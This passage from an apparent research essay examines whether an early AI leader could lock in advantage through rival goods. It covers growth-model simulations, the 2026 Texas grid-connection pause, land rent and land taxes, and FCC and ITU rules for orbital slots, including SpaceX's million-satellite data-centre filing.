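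Altogether 2,024 runs, or just over half, reached a hundredfold gap. That fraction is weak evidence about the real world because it depends on the ranges, especially the range for λx. Sytsma drew λx evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5% of his draws contain an intelligence explosion from the start. He based the upper limit on several guesses: that automation would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of the improvement would count towards the economy's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed would stay out of the follower's reach. If only an eighth stayed out of reach, the upper limit would fall to about 0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would contain an intelligence explosion.

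Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had an intelligence explosion. In the other 82, knowledge was spreading to the follower. An estimated 1,500 of the 4,000 draws had a negative λx, and roughly one in twenty of those reached a hundredfold gap, while the lead faded in more than half. These runs are the closest to the case that matters for strategy-stealing, in which followers can copy technology but still need chips. In them, rival hardware can preserve an early lead but seldom produces overwhelming dominance within 20 years.

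Of those 82 runs, 80 depended on the loop between income and hardware. The other two depended only on the loop between deployment and learning, while hardware was still plentiful. Leads often begin that way, but as the leader deploys more AI it runs short of chips, and further growth then depends on how much hardware it can build. These leads also took longer to grow. In a summary of the work, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion and about 10 years with one, although a few of the runs with an explosion took only three years.

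### Slowing the leader down

Sytsma went back to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and tested whether the follower could have prevented it. In the main test, the follower adopts one of two policy packages when the leader first becomes five times as rich, and keeps it in place until year 20. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips and infrastructure, which slows its research and its building. At medium strength, it cuts β and μ by a fifth, tightens the hardware limit, and makes the technology and hardware gaps close faster. Ecosystem containment uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so that the leader learns less from deployment.

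| Package | Strength | Hundredfold gaps avoided, intelligence explosion | Hundredfold gaps avoided, no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

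Denial works poorly against an intelligence explosion because the leader's technology keeps improving itself with the hardware it already has. When the lead depends on reinvestment, denial weakens several parts of the reinvestment loop at once. In the flywheel case, strong denial would change the comparison from 0.09 against 0.02 to about 0.044 against 0.042, so the lead would still grow, but by less than 1% a year. The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so small differences between them mean little.

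"Avoided" means that the leader was less than a hundred times as rich as the follower in year 20. In some of these runs, the leader was still more than fifty times as rich.

Sytsma concludes that a weak intervention early works better than a strong one later. This fits the runs with an intelligence explosion, where strong denial prevents about 25% of hundredfold gaps if it starts early but only 11.5% if it starts at a fivefold gap. It fits the other runs less well. In those, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial.

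Part of the advantage of acting early also comes from how he measures success. The equations don't make a large gap proportionally harder to shrink than a small one, but a leader that is five times as rich is closer to a hundredfold lead. In the flywheel case, it would need about 7 more years to reach that lead, while a leader that is twice as rich would need 12.

The follower also needs a way to carry out a denial policy. The model assumes it has one, but a latecomer that is itself waiting for chips has nothing to withhold.

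### Guesses and omissions

The two rates that drive the flywheel, β and ρ, are guesses. Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1 because no earlier technology offers a basis for estimating them. Yet with the flywheel's other values unchanged, the lead grows if β is above 0.2 and fades if it is below. Observers would therefore need to measure how much developers learn from running AI at scale, separately from what they learn through research.

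The rates also stay constant however large the gap becomes. In reality, a follower that is far behind may have more to copy and more reason to copy it. Sytsma acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would stop growing at some large but finite size.

Assuming that AI can perfectly substitute for human labour probably makes the leader's feedback too strong in the early years. Extra deployment adds less to output while people still do most of the work and AI can only partly replace them. Sytsma modelled imperfect substitution and found that it could change the size and timing of a lead without ruling out decisive advantages.

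The model simplifies trade even further. The follower can't buy the leader's chips or rent its AI, and there are no third countries to trade or form alliances with. Renting could help the follower, as it helped Chinese developers who used data centres in Southeast Asia, but the rent would add to the leader's income, which could pay for more hardware. With only two economies, the model also can't represent Davidson's argument that the countries outside a leading bloc can outgrow it by trading with one another.

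In the model, either economy can always build more hardware, and the gap closes by at least about 10% a year unless the leader's income keeps it open. This assumption is reasonable for chip factories but not for dam sites or anything else that exists in a fixed number. If neither economy could build more and no owner would sell, λh and μ would both be zero, so dh/dt would be zero and the gap in sites would stay where the head start had left it. The follower could keep copying technology, but as long as the leader learned from its larger operations, the technology gap would settle at β/(−λx) times the gap in sites and never close completely.

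## Land, power sites and grid connections

Data centre developers seldom run short of land. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But AI chips can run there only if someone can supply enough electricity. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, by September 2026. Epoch AI puts their capacity at 618 megawatts, about 0.7% of the most power the main Texas grid has ever supplied at once.

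A grid connection is a rival good, because a megawatt that one data centre draws is not available to another. Grid operators hand out connections through a queue.

### How an interconnection queue works

A developer applies to the grid operator for a connection of a certain size. The operator studies whether existing lines and power stations could supply it and, if not, which upgrades it would need. The developer pays for its share of the upgrades, signs a contract, builds, and then asks for permission to switch on. Operators have often studied applications in order of arrival, assuming for each one that the earlier projects go ahead.

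Suppose the lines into a district can carry another 1,000 megawatts. The first applicant asks for 600 and the second for 400. A third applicant gets nothing until somebody builds another line, even if it knows as much as the first two about running a data centre. If the first applicant never builds, its 600 megawatts stay unavailable until the operator removes it from the queue. Unowned capacity goes to whoever applies first, which is one of the conditions under which a rival good weakens the strategy-stealing argument.

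A place in the queue can be worth having even for a developer that will probably never build. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of finding a customer, and the connection would be worth $50 million if it did. The place is worth 0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million, so the developer will apply if applying costs only $100,000. It may also apply at several locations for the same data centre. Each speculative request lengthens the queue for everybody behind it.

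Deposits change this calculation. Under draft Texas rules, a project that withdraws would get back only 20% of what remains of its security deposit after paying the utility's costs, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). With a $5 million deposit, the speculator has a 95% chance of losing $4 million. The expected loss is $3.8 million, which is more than the place is worth.

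A deposit also penalises caution, as take-or-pay contracts for memory chips do, because a human-centred principal that cancels a project risks losing the same 80%. Texas regulators have proposed a standard contract that would also bill connected customers for a minimum level of demand, based on the peak they signed up for.

### The Texas queue and the pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, to audit every data centre waiting to connect and to connect no more until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large users have requested 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*,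 counts more than 1,800 projects. The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts.

Much of the 474 gigawatts was speculative. The commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, had said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A state law of 2025, Senate Bill 6, already required applicants to prove that they controlled a site, to pay for most of the grid upgrades they needed and to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas. In September, ERCOT sorted projects for its first group study, known as Batch Zero, which would decide how much power each could have. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the provisional result:

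| ERCOT's category | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 |

The top tier alone equals nearly three-quarters of the record demand, so real shortages would remain even if every excluded project were imaginary.

ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study on the day of the governor's order. It also stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. On 21 September, Abbott ordered a second pause, on environmental permits for data centres. That pause ended eight weeks later, when the state's environmental agency resumed normal reviews, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause.

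KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported on 3 December that ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the commission a week later. The pause may last longer for political reasons. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, has promised a moratorium on data centres, and legislators have filed several bills to restrict them.

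The order had two large exemptions. It didn't cover sites that generate all their own power without connecting to ERCOT's grid, or sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside that grid, such as El Paso.

The pause shows that a place in a queue is a much weaker claim than possession. The state could suspend, reorder or cancel places in the queue. The proposed standard contract would also let ERCOT reassign transmission capacity that a customer already holds, in specified circumstances. But a pause on new connections doesn't affect existing ones, so it protects the developers that connected first. If a cautious majority froze connections to give itself time to think, an early mover could keep earning from its existing sites while latecomers waited.

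### Ways around the queue

A grid connection is scarce only to the extent that a developer cannot do without it. For most developers, delay matters more than the price of electricity. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $30,000, draw one kilowatt and lose a fifth of their value each year. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they use about $440 of electricity a year. Doubling the price of power would add another $440, whereas leaving them in storage for a year would lose $6,000 of their value. An expensive substitute for a grid connection is therefore worth buying if it is ready sooner.

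On-site gas is the usual choice. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections as ERCOT Queue Tops 1,800* describes gas generators as the remaining workaround, with some harm to nearby rural communities. Kern observes that projects under construction tend to have their own power and a customer, and mentions a gas plant with no grid connection that Chevron is building for Microsoft. But gas plants face delays too. Customers for large turbines faced waits of several years in 2025, and the September pause covered the air permits that a plant needs.

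Batteries are quicker to install but only store electricity. They suit a data centre that can draw from the grid except when demand is highest, or one that Senate Bill 6 requires to accept disconnection in an emergency. Supplying 100 megawatts for four hours takes 400 megawatt-hours of storage, which would cost $80 million at an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour. A developer with no grid connection would still need a generator to charge the batteries.

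Reopened nuclear plants already have a site, cooling water and power lines. In 2024, the American power company Constellation announced that it would spend $1.6 billion, or roughly $1,900 per kilowatt, to reopen an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for Microsoft, with a target date of 2028. Only a few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart.

Sites abroad make the supply much larger. Trammell notes that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states for the oil, since the local labour adds little. Building abroad can still take several years, and the developer may need American permission to use the chips there. Other governments can also impose pauses, such as the year-long one New York began in July 2026.

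These substitutes suggest that a good place in the Texas queue gives its holder a lead of months or a few years and is unlikely to give permanent control. They also limit what the holder can charge, because buyers won't pay more for a connection than a substitute would cost them, including the cost of any delay.

### Rent

David Ricardo, an English economist, used the same reasoning in 1817 to explain why landlords with good soil could charge farmers for using it. Rent in his sense is the difference between what a site yields and what the same effort yields on the worst site still worth using.

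Suppose identical wind farms cost $6 million a year to run, including a normal return for investors. The three available sites differ only in how hard the wind blows:

| Site | Megawatt-hours a year | Rent at $30 per megawatt-hour | Rent at $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 300,000 | $3 million | $6 million |
| Plain | 200,000 | None | $2 million |
| Valley | 150,000 | Not worth building | None |

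At $30, the farm on the ridge earns $9 million, and the ridge's owner could charge up to $3 million for the use of the land. When demand pushes the price to $40, developers start to build in the valley and the ridge's rent doubles, although its owner has done nothing new. An early mover would have claimed the ridge, so a latecomer would have to build in the valley and would earn no rent, even if it used the same turbines equally well.

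Better technology doesn't close this gap, even when everybody has it. If a new turbine raised output by half on every site and the price stayed at $40, the ridge would earn $12 million in rent and the valley $3 million, so the difference would grow from $6 million to $9 million. In practice, the extra electricity would probably lower the price, which would reduce both rents.

### Growth when land is the limit

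If AI and robots can do all human work, the economy can make more "workers" as well as more machines, and things nobody can make, such as land, become more important. Anton Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a similar situation before industrialisation, when land was scarce and population grew until it met the limits of the land. Land was then far more valuable, relative to other things, than it is now. After the Industrial Revolution, labour became the scarce factor and wages rose about twentyfold along with output.

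Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a return of the older kind of scarcity. They count robots, power plants, factories and computing power as reproducible, and land, space, minerals and sunlight as fixed. A grid connection is closer to the first group, since companies can build more lines, but the land under it belongs to the second. Once machines can replace people at every task, output is

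Y = A(K + L)^α · M^(1−α),

where A is technology, K is machines, L is human labour, M is the fixed factor and 1 − α is its share of income. If that share is 10%, doubling all the machines and workers raises output by a factor of 2^0.9, or about 1.87. Each new machine adds less than the last one did, and eventually people stop building more. In a simulation with a 10% share, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

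*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025) uses a similar equation but lets technology keep improving. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. With 1% progress and a 5% share, the economy would grow at 20% a year. If capital accounted for only a third of income and labor for the rest, the same progress would give about 1.5%. Land slows growth in this model, but growth can still be very fast.

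The limit seems far away, since natural resources earn less than 5% of world income and people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. However, the equation assumes that land's share never changes. If machines were a poor substitute for land, output would eventually stop growing and nearly all income would go to landowners. Korinek reached that result in earlier work with Joseph Stiglitz. As quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz*, a page from a group that campaigns for land taxes, they warned that owners of factors such as land "absorb all the rents" and that workers might have to move to cheaper, more distant housing. Abilene is a small example of pressure on housing, with rents up nearly 50% during the data-centre boom.

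Even a constant 5% share can matter to the contest between principals. The models don't follow different owners, but the equation makes it possible to work out what would happen to them. Suppose everyone saves the same fraction of income, nobody sells land, and labour's share has fallen to almost nothing. Let k be one party's share of all machines and m its share of all land. It receives 0.95k + 0.05m of all income, and its share of machines changes at the rate

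dk/dt = 0.05 · i · (m − k),

where i is yearly investment divided by the stock of machines. Over time, k moves towards m, so everybody's share of the economy approaches their share of the land.

A growth maximiser with all the land but only 1% of the machines would start with about 6% of income. If i were 20%, the maximiser would own half of the machines after 69 years. Output would have doubled about twenty times by then, so this gain is slow compared with the growth of the economy. But it is lasting, and the strategy-stealing argument rules out lasting gains of this kind. A market in land would weaken the effect, since latecomers could buy sites, as in the head-start example.

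Rents need not rise just because AI makes other things cheaper. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that in a simple economy the rent on fixed goods rises only if people spend less in total on the goods that automation has made cheap. Suppose a household spends 60 of its 100 on such goods and their price halves. If it then buys one and a half times as many, it spends 45, which leaves 15 more to bid for well-located land and other things. If it buys three times as many, it spends 90 and has 30 less to bid with. Song used generative AI extensively, and the proofs had not yet had a final check by hand, but this result follows directly from the tastes the model assumes. Those tastes are restrictive, and the model leaves out land's role in producing the cheap goods, an omission that matters for data centres.

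### Taxing site owners

An owner can't hide a site or move it abroad, and taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. A majority that missed the best sites could therefore tax the rent from them and let the early movers keep the sites. The American writer Henry George proposed in 1879 to fund government this way, and some countries, including Denmark and Estonia, tax land separately from the buildings on it.

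When electricity costs $40, an 80% tax on rent takes $4.8 million from the owner of the ridge and nothing from the owner of the valley, and all three wind farms keep running. A $1 million tax on each farm would close the one in the valley, which earns no rent to pay it with.

The tax also lowers the price of the site. If investors expect a 5% return, a rent of $6 million a year makes the ridge worth $120 million. After the tax, the owner keeps $1.2 million a year and the site is worth $24 million. An early mover that claimed the ridge for nothing loses most of its windfall, while a latecomer can buy it for a fifth of the earlier price, although it will then owe the tax. If the government divided the proceeds equally among everyone, income from land would depend much less on who held the title, and wealth would shift towards landowners more slowly.

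Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, include land in a plan for taxation after AI has displaced most labour. They point out that taxing the return people need to invest reduces investment, while taxing rent does not. They would tax the rents from unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, and expect these taxes to become more valuable as income from work declines.

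For general revenue, Korinek and Lockwood first recommend taxing consumption, including AI services that people buy for their own use. A growth maximiser would pay almost nothing, because it reinvests everything. They discuss this problem for autonomous AI systems, whose growing use of resources might produce no human consumption to tax. An obedient AI whose owner only wants to expand would pose much the same problem for a tax office. For the stage when AI systems are autonomous, they propose taxing the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. A tax at that rate would cut a growth maximiser's growth from, say, 20% a year to about 16%.

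Capital can move to escape a tax, but land cannot. If one of two countries raised its tax on capital, investors could put all their new money into the other. Trammell calculates that the second country would have twice as much capital after about a decade with a 5% return, but after only a year with a 100% return. Texas already gives up more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks for data centres, which developers can build elsewhere if they dislike the terms.

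Trammell doubts that land taxes would be enough on their own. They can't exceed the rent, or nobody would want to own the land, so today they could raise at most about 5% of world income. That share might stay low for a long time before rising towards 100% in a world full of solar panels and robot factories. It is also hard to separate the value of land from the value of what people have added to it. For example, the price of a site with a grid connection reflects both upgrades the owner paid for and a favourable position near a line with spare capacity.

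Site owners can withhold information about a site even though they can't hide the site itself. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power* that when Texas asked 377 data-centre companies about their water and power use, only 28 replied. After the governor made a grid connection conditional on answering, 95% of the projects in the audit responded. Only six of more than 400 had agreed by 3 December to let ERCOT publish their answers, but a tax office would not need the answers to be published. It would need a penalty that owners cared about, and losing a grid connection matters less to owners of sites that generate their own power.

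A rent tax does not change who controls the land. A growth maximiser might pay the full rent to keep a port or power station that helped it claim other sites. The majority would then need other powers, such as ERCOT's proposed right to reassign capacity, or would have to take the site and compensate the owner.

### Would the state still serve its citizens?

Taxing site owners helps human-centred principals only if they still have a say in what the government does. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and supplies the revenue, governments will have less reason to listen, and people could lose influence without anybody seizing power or any AI disobeying its owner.

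The Stargate campus in Abilene is a small example of a revenue source that depends little on local workers. Oracle's representatives say the city will collect about $30 million a year from the campus, even after a tax abatement. They promise 1,000 long-term jobs, but the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100. A city with many such sites would have to worry more about losing the sites' owner than its workers.

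Taxes on land could strengthen this effect. A state funded by land rent, like one funded by oil, can pay its officials and police without taxing wages. The tax would move income from the early movers to whoever controls the treasury, whose obedient AIs would carry out the budget.

Trammell considers a similar argument, that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. He replies that the ability to cause destruction also gives people power, and that AI may spread this ability more widely, for example by helping people to make biological weapons. He hopes societies can arrange for ordinary people to keep enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. He compares this to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now get from going to the gym.

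This shows that democracy could survive the loss of labour's value, but it doesn't identify an arrangement that would make it survive. Trammell himself says that a robotic army might make revolutions much easier to suppress. He also gives a more practical reason for hope, which is that redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments will no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard.

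Texas voters elected a governor who had promised to halt data centres, so citizens there can still obstruct site owners. But those voters were still the state's workers and taxpayers, so we can't tell from the election how much influence they would have without those roles. If voters wanted to rely on a land tax later, they would have to pass it while they still had that influence and find a way to stop a later government from keeping the money.

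## Orbital slots and radio frequencies

A satellite operator needs an orbit clear of other satellites and radio frequencies on which other signals won't drown out its own. Operators mostly get both by applying early, through a procedure that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs for its member states. In 2026 AI companies began applying too, and one asked for room for a million satellites that would work as data centres.

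### What is rival about an orbit

A satellite 35,786 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground and a fixed dish can point at it permanently. This geostationary orbit is a ring about 265,000 kilometres long. It has plenty of room for satellites, but radio interference limits how many can use it. A dish receives signals from a cone of sky, and if two satellites inside that cone use the same frequency, their signals interfere.

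In *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, kept its rule that neighbouring satellites using the same frequencies should normally be two degrees apart, or about 1,500 kilometres. Satellites can serve the mainland United States from an arc of 88 degrees, which has room for 45 positions per frequency band. That number depends partly on technology. The FCC used to require three or four degrees and cut the distance in 1983, so better equipment, which anyone can copy, increased the number of positions, which are a rival good.

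Satellites in low orbits, a few hundred kilometres up, move across the sky, so an operator needs many to keep one in view. Two systems using the same frequencies interfere only when their satellites line up as seen from the ground, so they can share a band if they coordinate.

Collisions are a bigger problem in low orbits than in the geostationary ring. If nobody steered, close approaches would rise with the square of the number of satellites, so ten times as many satellites would have a hundred times as many. Altitude also matters, because the thin air at 500 kilometres usually drags a dead satellite down within years, while one at 1,000 kilometres can stay up for centuries.

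Data centres have a further reason to crowd together. They need constant power, and solar panels in low orbit work best in a plane that follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. At an altitude of 600 kilometres, an orbit in that plane is about 43,800 kilometres long. If operators kept satellites 10 kilometres apart (an invented figure), one ring would hold about 4,400, and a million satellites would fill nearly 230 rings. Satellites orbiting in opposite directions at the same altitude would meet almost head-on, at about 15 kilometres a second.

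### The ITU's procedure

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a company applies through a national regulator such as the FCC. For most satellites the procedure then runs as follows:

1. **Filing.** The government describes the planned orbits, frequencies and signal strengths. The ITU publishes the filing, and the date it arrived sets its priority.
2. **Coordination.** The government seeks agreement from those whose earlier filings the new system might disturb. If the talks fail, the ITU can still record the newcomer, on condition that it does not interfere with the earlier system.
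3. **Bringing into use.** Within seven years of filing, the operator must have a working satellite in the planned orbit and keep it there for 90 days. Otherwise the filing lapses.
4. **Recording.** The ITU enters the frequencies in its Master International Frequency Register, and later systems must then protect them for as long as they stay in use.

Registering a satellite system doesn't give its operator the right to sell services everywhere, because each country decides which satellites may serve customers on its territory. But an early filing date is valuable, because the operator can wait for later applicants to negotiate with it.

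### Paper satellites

Filing a claim costs a tiny fraction of what a satellite costs. In the race for ten sites, a head start was worth more the faster the early mover could claim sites. A party that has to build satellites to make its claims can go only as fast as its factories and rockets allow. If a document counts as a claim, there is almost no limit on speed, and a party that files one day early can claim everything.

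Around 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with about 100,000 people and no satellites, filed for 16 geostationary positions. After protests from established operators, it settled for six, which it rented to foreign companies.

The seven-year deadline did little to stop this in low orbits. Zhang explains in a set of ITU slides, *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems*, that one satellite in one orbital plane was enough to bring a filing into use, even a filing for thousands of satellites. A US proposal published by the FCC quoted a warning about a "resurgence" of "paper satellite networks", meaning systems that exist only as filings.

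In November 2019 the ITU's members agreed on deployment milestones. According to de Selding's *International regulators adopt deployment-milestone regulations for satellite constellations*, they hoped to filter out networks that would reserve spectrum but never be built. Under the rules described in the ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, an operator in the bands concerned must deploy 10% of its constellation within nine years of filing (two years after the seven-year period ends), 50% within 12 years and all of it within 14.

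If an operator misses a milestone, its filing shrinks to ten times the number of satellites it has in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, or the exact number at the third. For example, if a government files for 10,000 satellites and the operator has 60 in orbit after nine years, the filing shrinks to 600. If the operator then has 200 in orbit after twelve years, the filing shrinks to 400, and if it has 250 at the third milestone, the filing shrinks to 250.

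So a paper claim now expires, but slowly. For nine years, other operators may have to negotiate over 9,940 satellites that nobody has built. That delay may be tolerable in an industry that takes a decade to plan a constellation, but in an economy that doubled every year, output would grow 512-fold before the first milestone.

### Paying for priority

The FCC's order of July 2026 offers American applicants a choice, which Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 3)* summarises:

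| | With priority | Without priority |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Equal to others in the same yearly round, ahead of later rounds | Must operate compatibly with existing and future systems |
| Bond | $10 million, falling as satellites go up | None |
| First satellite | No separate deadline | 7 years |
| 10% deployed | No separate deadline | 9 years |
| 50% deployed | 6 years | 12 years |
| All deployed | 9 years | 14 years |

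A round stays open from January to October, and everyone who applies in that time gets the same status, so applying a few weeks earlier gives no advantage. Priority over later rounds is temporary. Systems in a later round must protect earlier ones until ten years after the FCC first licenses a system from that later round or lets one into the American market. After that, they share the spectrum with the earlier systems under a standard formula.

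A system that misses its six-year target keeps its permission but drops to a later round. If the FCC licensed a system on 1 July 2027 and fewer than half of its satellites were in orbit by 30 June 2033, the system would move from the 2027 round to the 2033 round, as if its owner had just applied.

The bond is meant to deter speculation, as deposits do in the Texas grid queue. With A satellites authorised and D deployed, the operator must keep a bond of

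B = $10,000,000 × (1 − D/(0.9A)),

which reaches zero when 90% are in orbit. Because the starting amount is the same for every system, it works out at $100,000 per satellite for a system of 100 and $10 per satellite for a system of a million. An earlier proposal tied the bond to size, and Amazon estimated that a system of 15,000 would have needed $135 million. The FCC preferred a flat amount because it did not want to discourage large constellations, but the result is that exaggeration costs nothing extra.

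Viasat, a satellite company, argued that the long deadlines would also encourage operators to inflate their numbers. The FCC answered that the risk is lower for operators without priority, because they can't hold the spectrum against others, and that every licensee pays annual fees. This answer is reasonable for radio frequencies but doesn't address altitudes.

SpaceX and Amazon each asked for rules that suited their positions. SpaceX, which already had thousands of satellites in orbit, wanted to keep strict deadlines for systems with priority and warned that longer ones would invite speculative applications. Amazon, which was behind on deployment, asked the FCC to accept launch delays as grounds for an extension. TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026) reports that the company had 331 satellites in orbit out of the 1,616 it needed by July 2026. Stan (2026), in *FCC gives Amazon Leo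 more time on satellite deployment*, reports that the FCC waived the deadline over SpaceX's opposition but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028. Amazon had held a licence since 2020, but that did not protect its priority once it fell behind schedule.

### A million data centres

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would run AI, a project it later named Starmind. There were then 16,910 satellites in orbit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026). The FCC approved the plan on 25 November. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, cites a list of nine companies with similar plans from the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space. Five are American, and only SpaceX has FCC approval so far. Another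 applicant, Starcloud, wants 88,000 satellites, according to a headline in Advanced Television's *FCC approves extra 7,500 Starlink satellites* (2026).

Opponents raised quite different objections:

- Amazon called the application "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and said deployment would take more than 220 years, as Crisolago, in *Amazon tried to kill Musk's plan for 1 million AI satellites*, reports. It added that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist.
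- The Secure World Foundation asked the FCC to deny or defer SpaceX's requests to be excused from the processing round, the milestones and the bond until the company supplied enough technical detail to judge the risks at full scale.
- The American Astronomical Society said the satellites would damage astronomy and people's view of the night sky. An environmental group called approval without an environmental review reckless.

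The FCC replied that it has no authority over astronomy or the environment. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reports that SpaceX promised measures to prevent collisions, including checking each satellite at a low altitude before raising it.

Amazon competes with SpaceX and is short of its own targets, but its figure of 220 years for a million satellites, or about 4,500 a year, is a useful comparison with SpaceX's deadlines. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites* reports that SpaceX expects to begin deployment as early as 2028. The licence requires one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Even if it started in January 2028, SpaceX would need to launch nearly 13,000 satellites a year to meet the 2035 deadline, then about 133,000 a year for three years and 250,000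 a year for the last two. The company has warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be profitable, according to a Reuters report cited in Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

### Does the filing secure a lasting position?

SpaceX gained very little on radio frequencies. The satellites will communicate mainly by laser, whose narrow beams rarely interfere with one another. SpaceX asked for radio bands only "on a non-interference, unprotected basis", according to the FCC, and TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* describes them as backup and emergency links. SpaceX's deadlines are also those of the track without priority. A competitor that applies next year won't have to give Starmind priority in the use of radio frequencies.

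The permission will shrink unless SpaceX builds quickly. If it launched 4,500 satellites a year from 2028, it would have about 36,000 in November 2035, well short of 100,000. Under the FCC's general rule for systems without priority, it would then lose permission for the other 964,000. The ITU's more lenient formula would allow 360,000. But the FCC sometimes waives deadlines, as in the Amazon case, and it might do so again for an operator it wants to encourage.

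Altitudes are different, because nobody assigns them. The FCC reviews an American applicant's plans for avoiding debris and can refuse or delay approval. In January 2026 it approved 7,500 more of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites but deferred a decision on 14,988 others, including those meant for orbits above 600 kilometres. For Starmind, SpaceX had asked for altitudes of up to 2,000 kilometres, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. The FCC approved 500 to 1,002 kilometres, and SpaceX must file more debris documents before it uses some of the higher altitudes. These decisions don't bind a foreign operator that wants the same sun-facing planes, nor do they reserve a place for one.

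Whoever fills those planes first will therefore hold them by occupying them. A latecomer could legally launch into the same ring, but it would have to avoid tens of thousands of satellites and might find no customer or insurer willing to take the risk. It could instead go higher, where debris lasts longer, or accept a plane with less sunlight and carry batteries.

An owner has to keep renewing such possession, as it would a lead in chips. If satellites last five years, keeping a million in orbit means launching 200,000 replacements a year. If the owner stopped replacing them, the lower orbits would empty within a decade or so. Renewal is easier in the geostationary ring, where one satellite holds a position for fifteen or twenty years and the owner can then put another in its place. The FCC has granted most renewals, though it has not settled when an owner should expect one. In either orbit,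 an owner can hold a position indefinitely by keeping it in constant use, but an unused filing lapses.

### Places reserved for latecomers

Countries that couldn't yet afford satellites saw this problem in 1976. That December, equatorial countries including Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia and Kenya met in Bogotá and declared that each had sovereignty over the part of the geostationary ring above its territory. They argued that the ring depends on the earth's gravity and is a natural resource of the countries below it, so the Outer Space Treaty's ban on national appropriation did not apply. Under the declaration, anyone placing a satellite there permanently would need permission from the country below.

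Other governments rejected the Bogotá Declaration, and operators kept launching satellites without asking the equatorial states for permission. The declaration would have replaced one arbitrary allocation with another, since a poor country far from the equator would have got nothing.

The complaint behind it had more success. In 1977 the ITU adopted a plan that gave countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific orbital positions and channels for satellite television, and it added the Americas in 1983. In 1988 another plan reserved at least one geostationary position for every member state, with 800 megahertz of spectrum in each direction, enough for a national communications satellite. A country keeps this allotment even if it doesn't use it, so it could wait thirty years and then buy a satellite from whoever makes the best one at that time.

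Reserved capacity stays idle until its owner uses it, and neighbouring satellite systems can make it less usable in the meantime. Operators added so many systems around the reserved broadcasting positions that in 2019 the ITU had to give dozens of developing countries a special chance to obtain new positions. The plans also cover only certain geostationary bands, so no country has a reserved share of the low orbits that data centres would use.

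### How the rule changes the race

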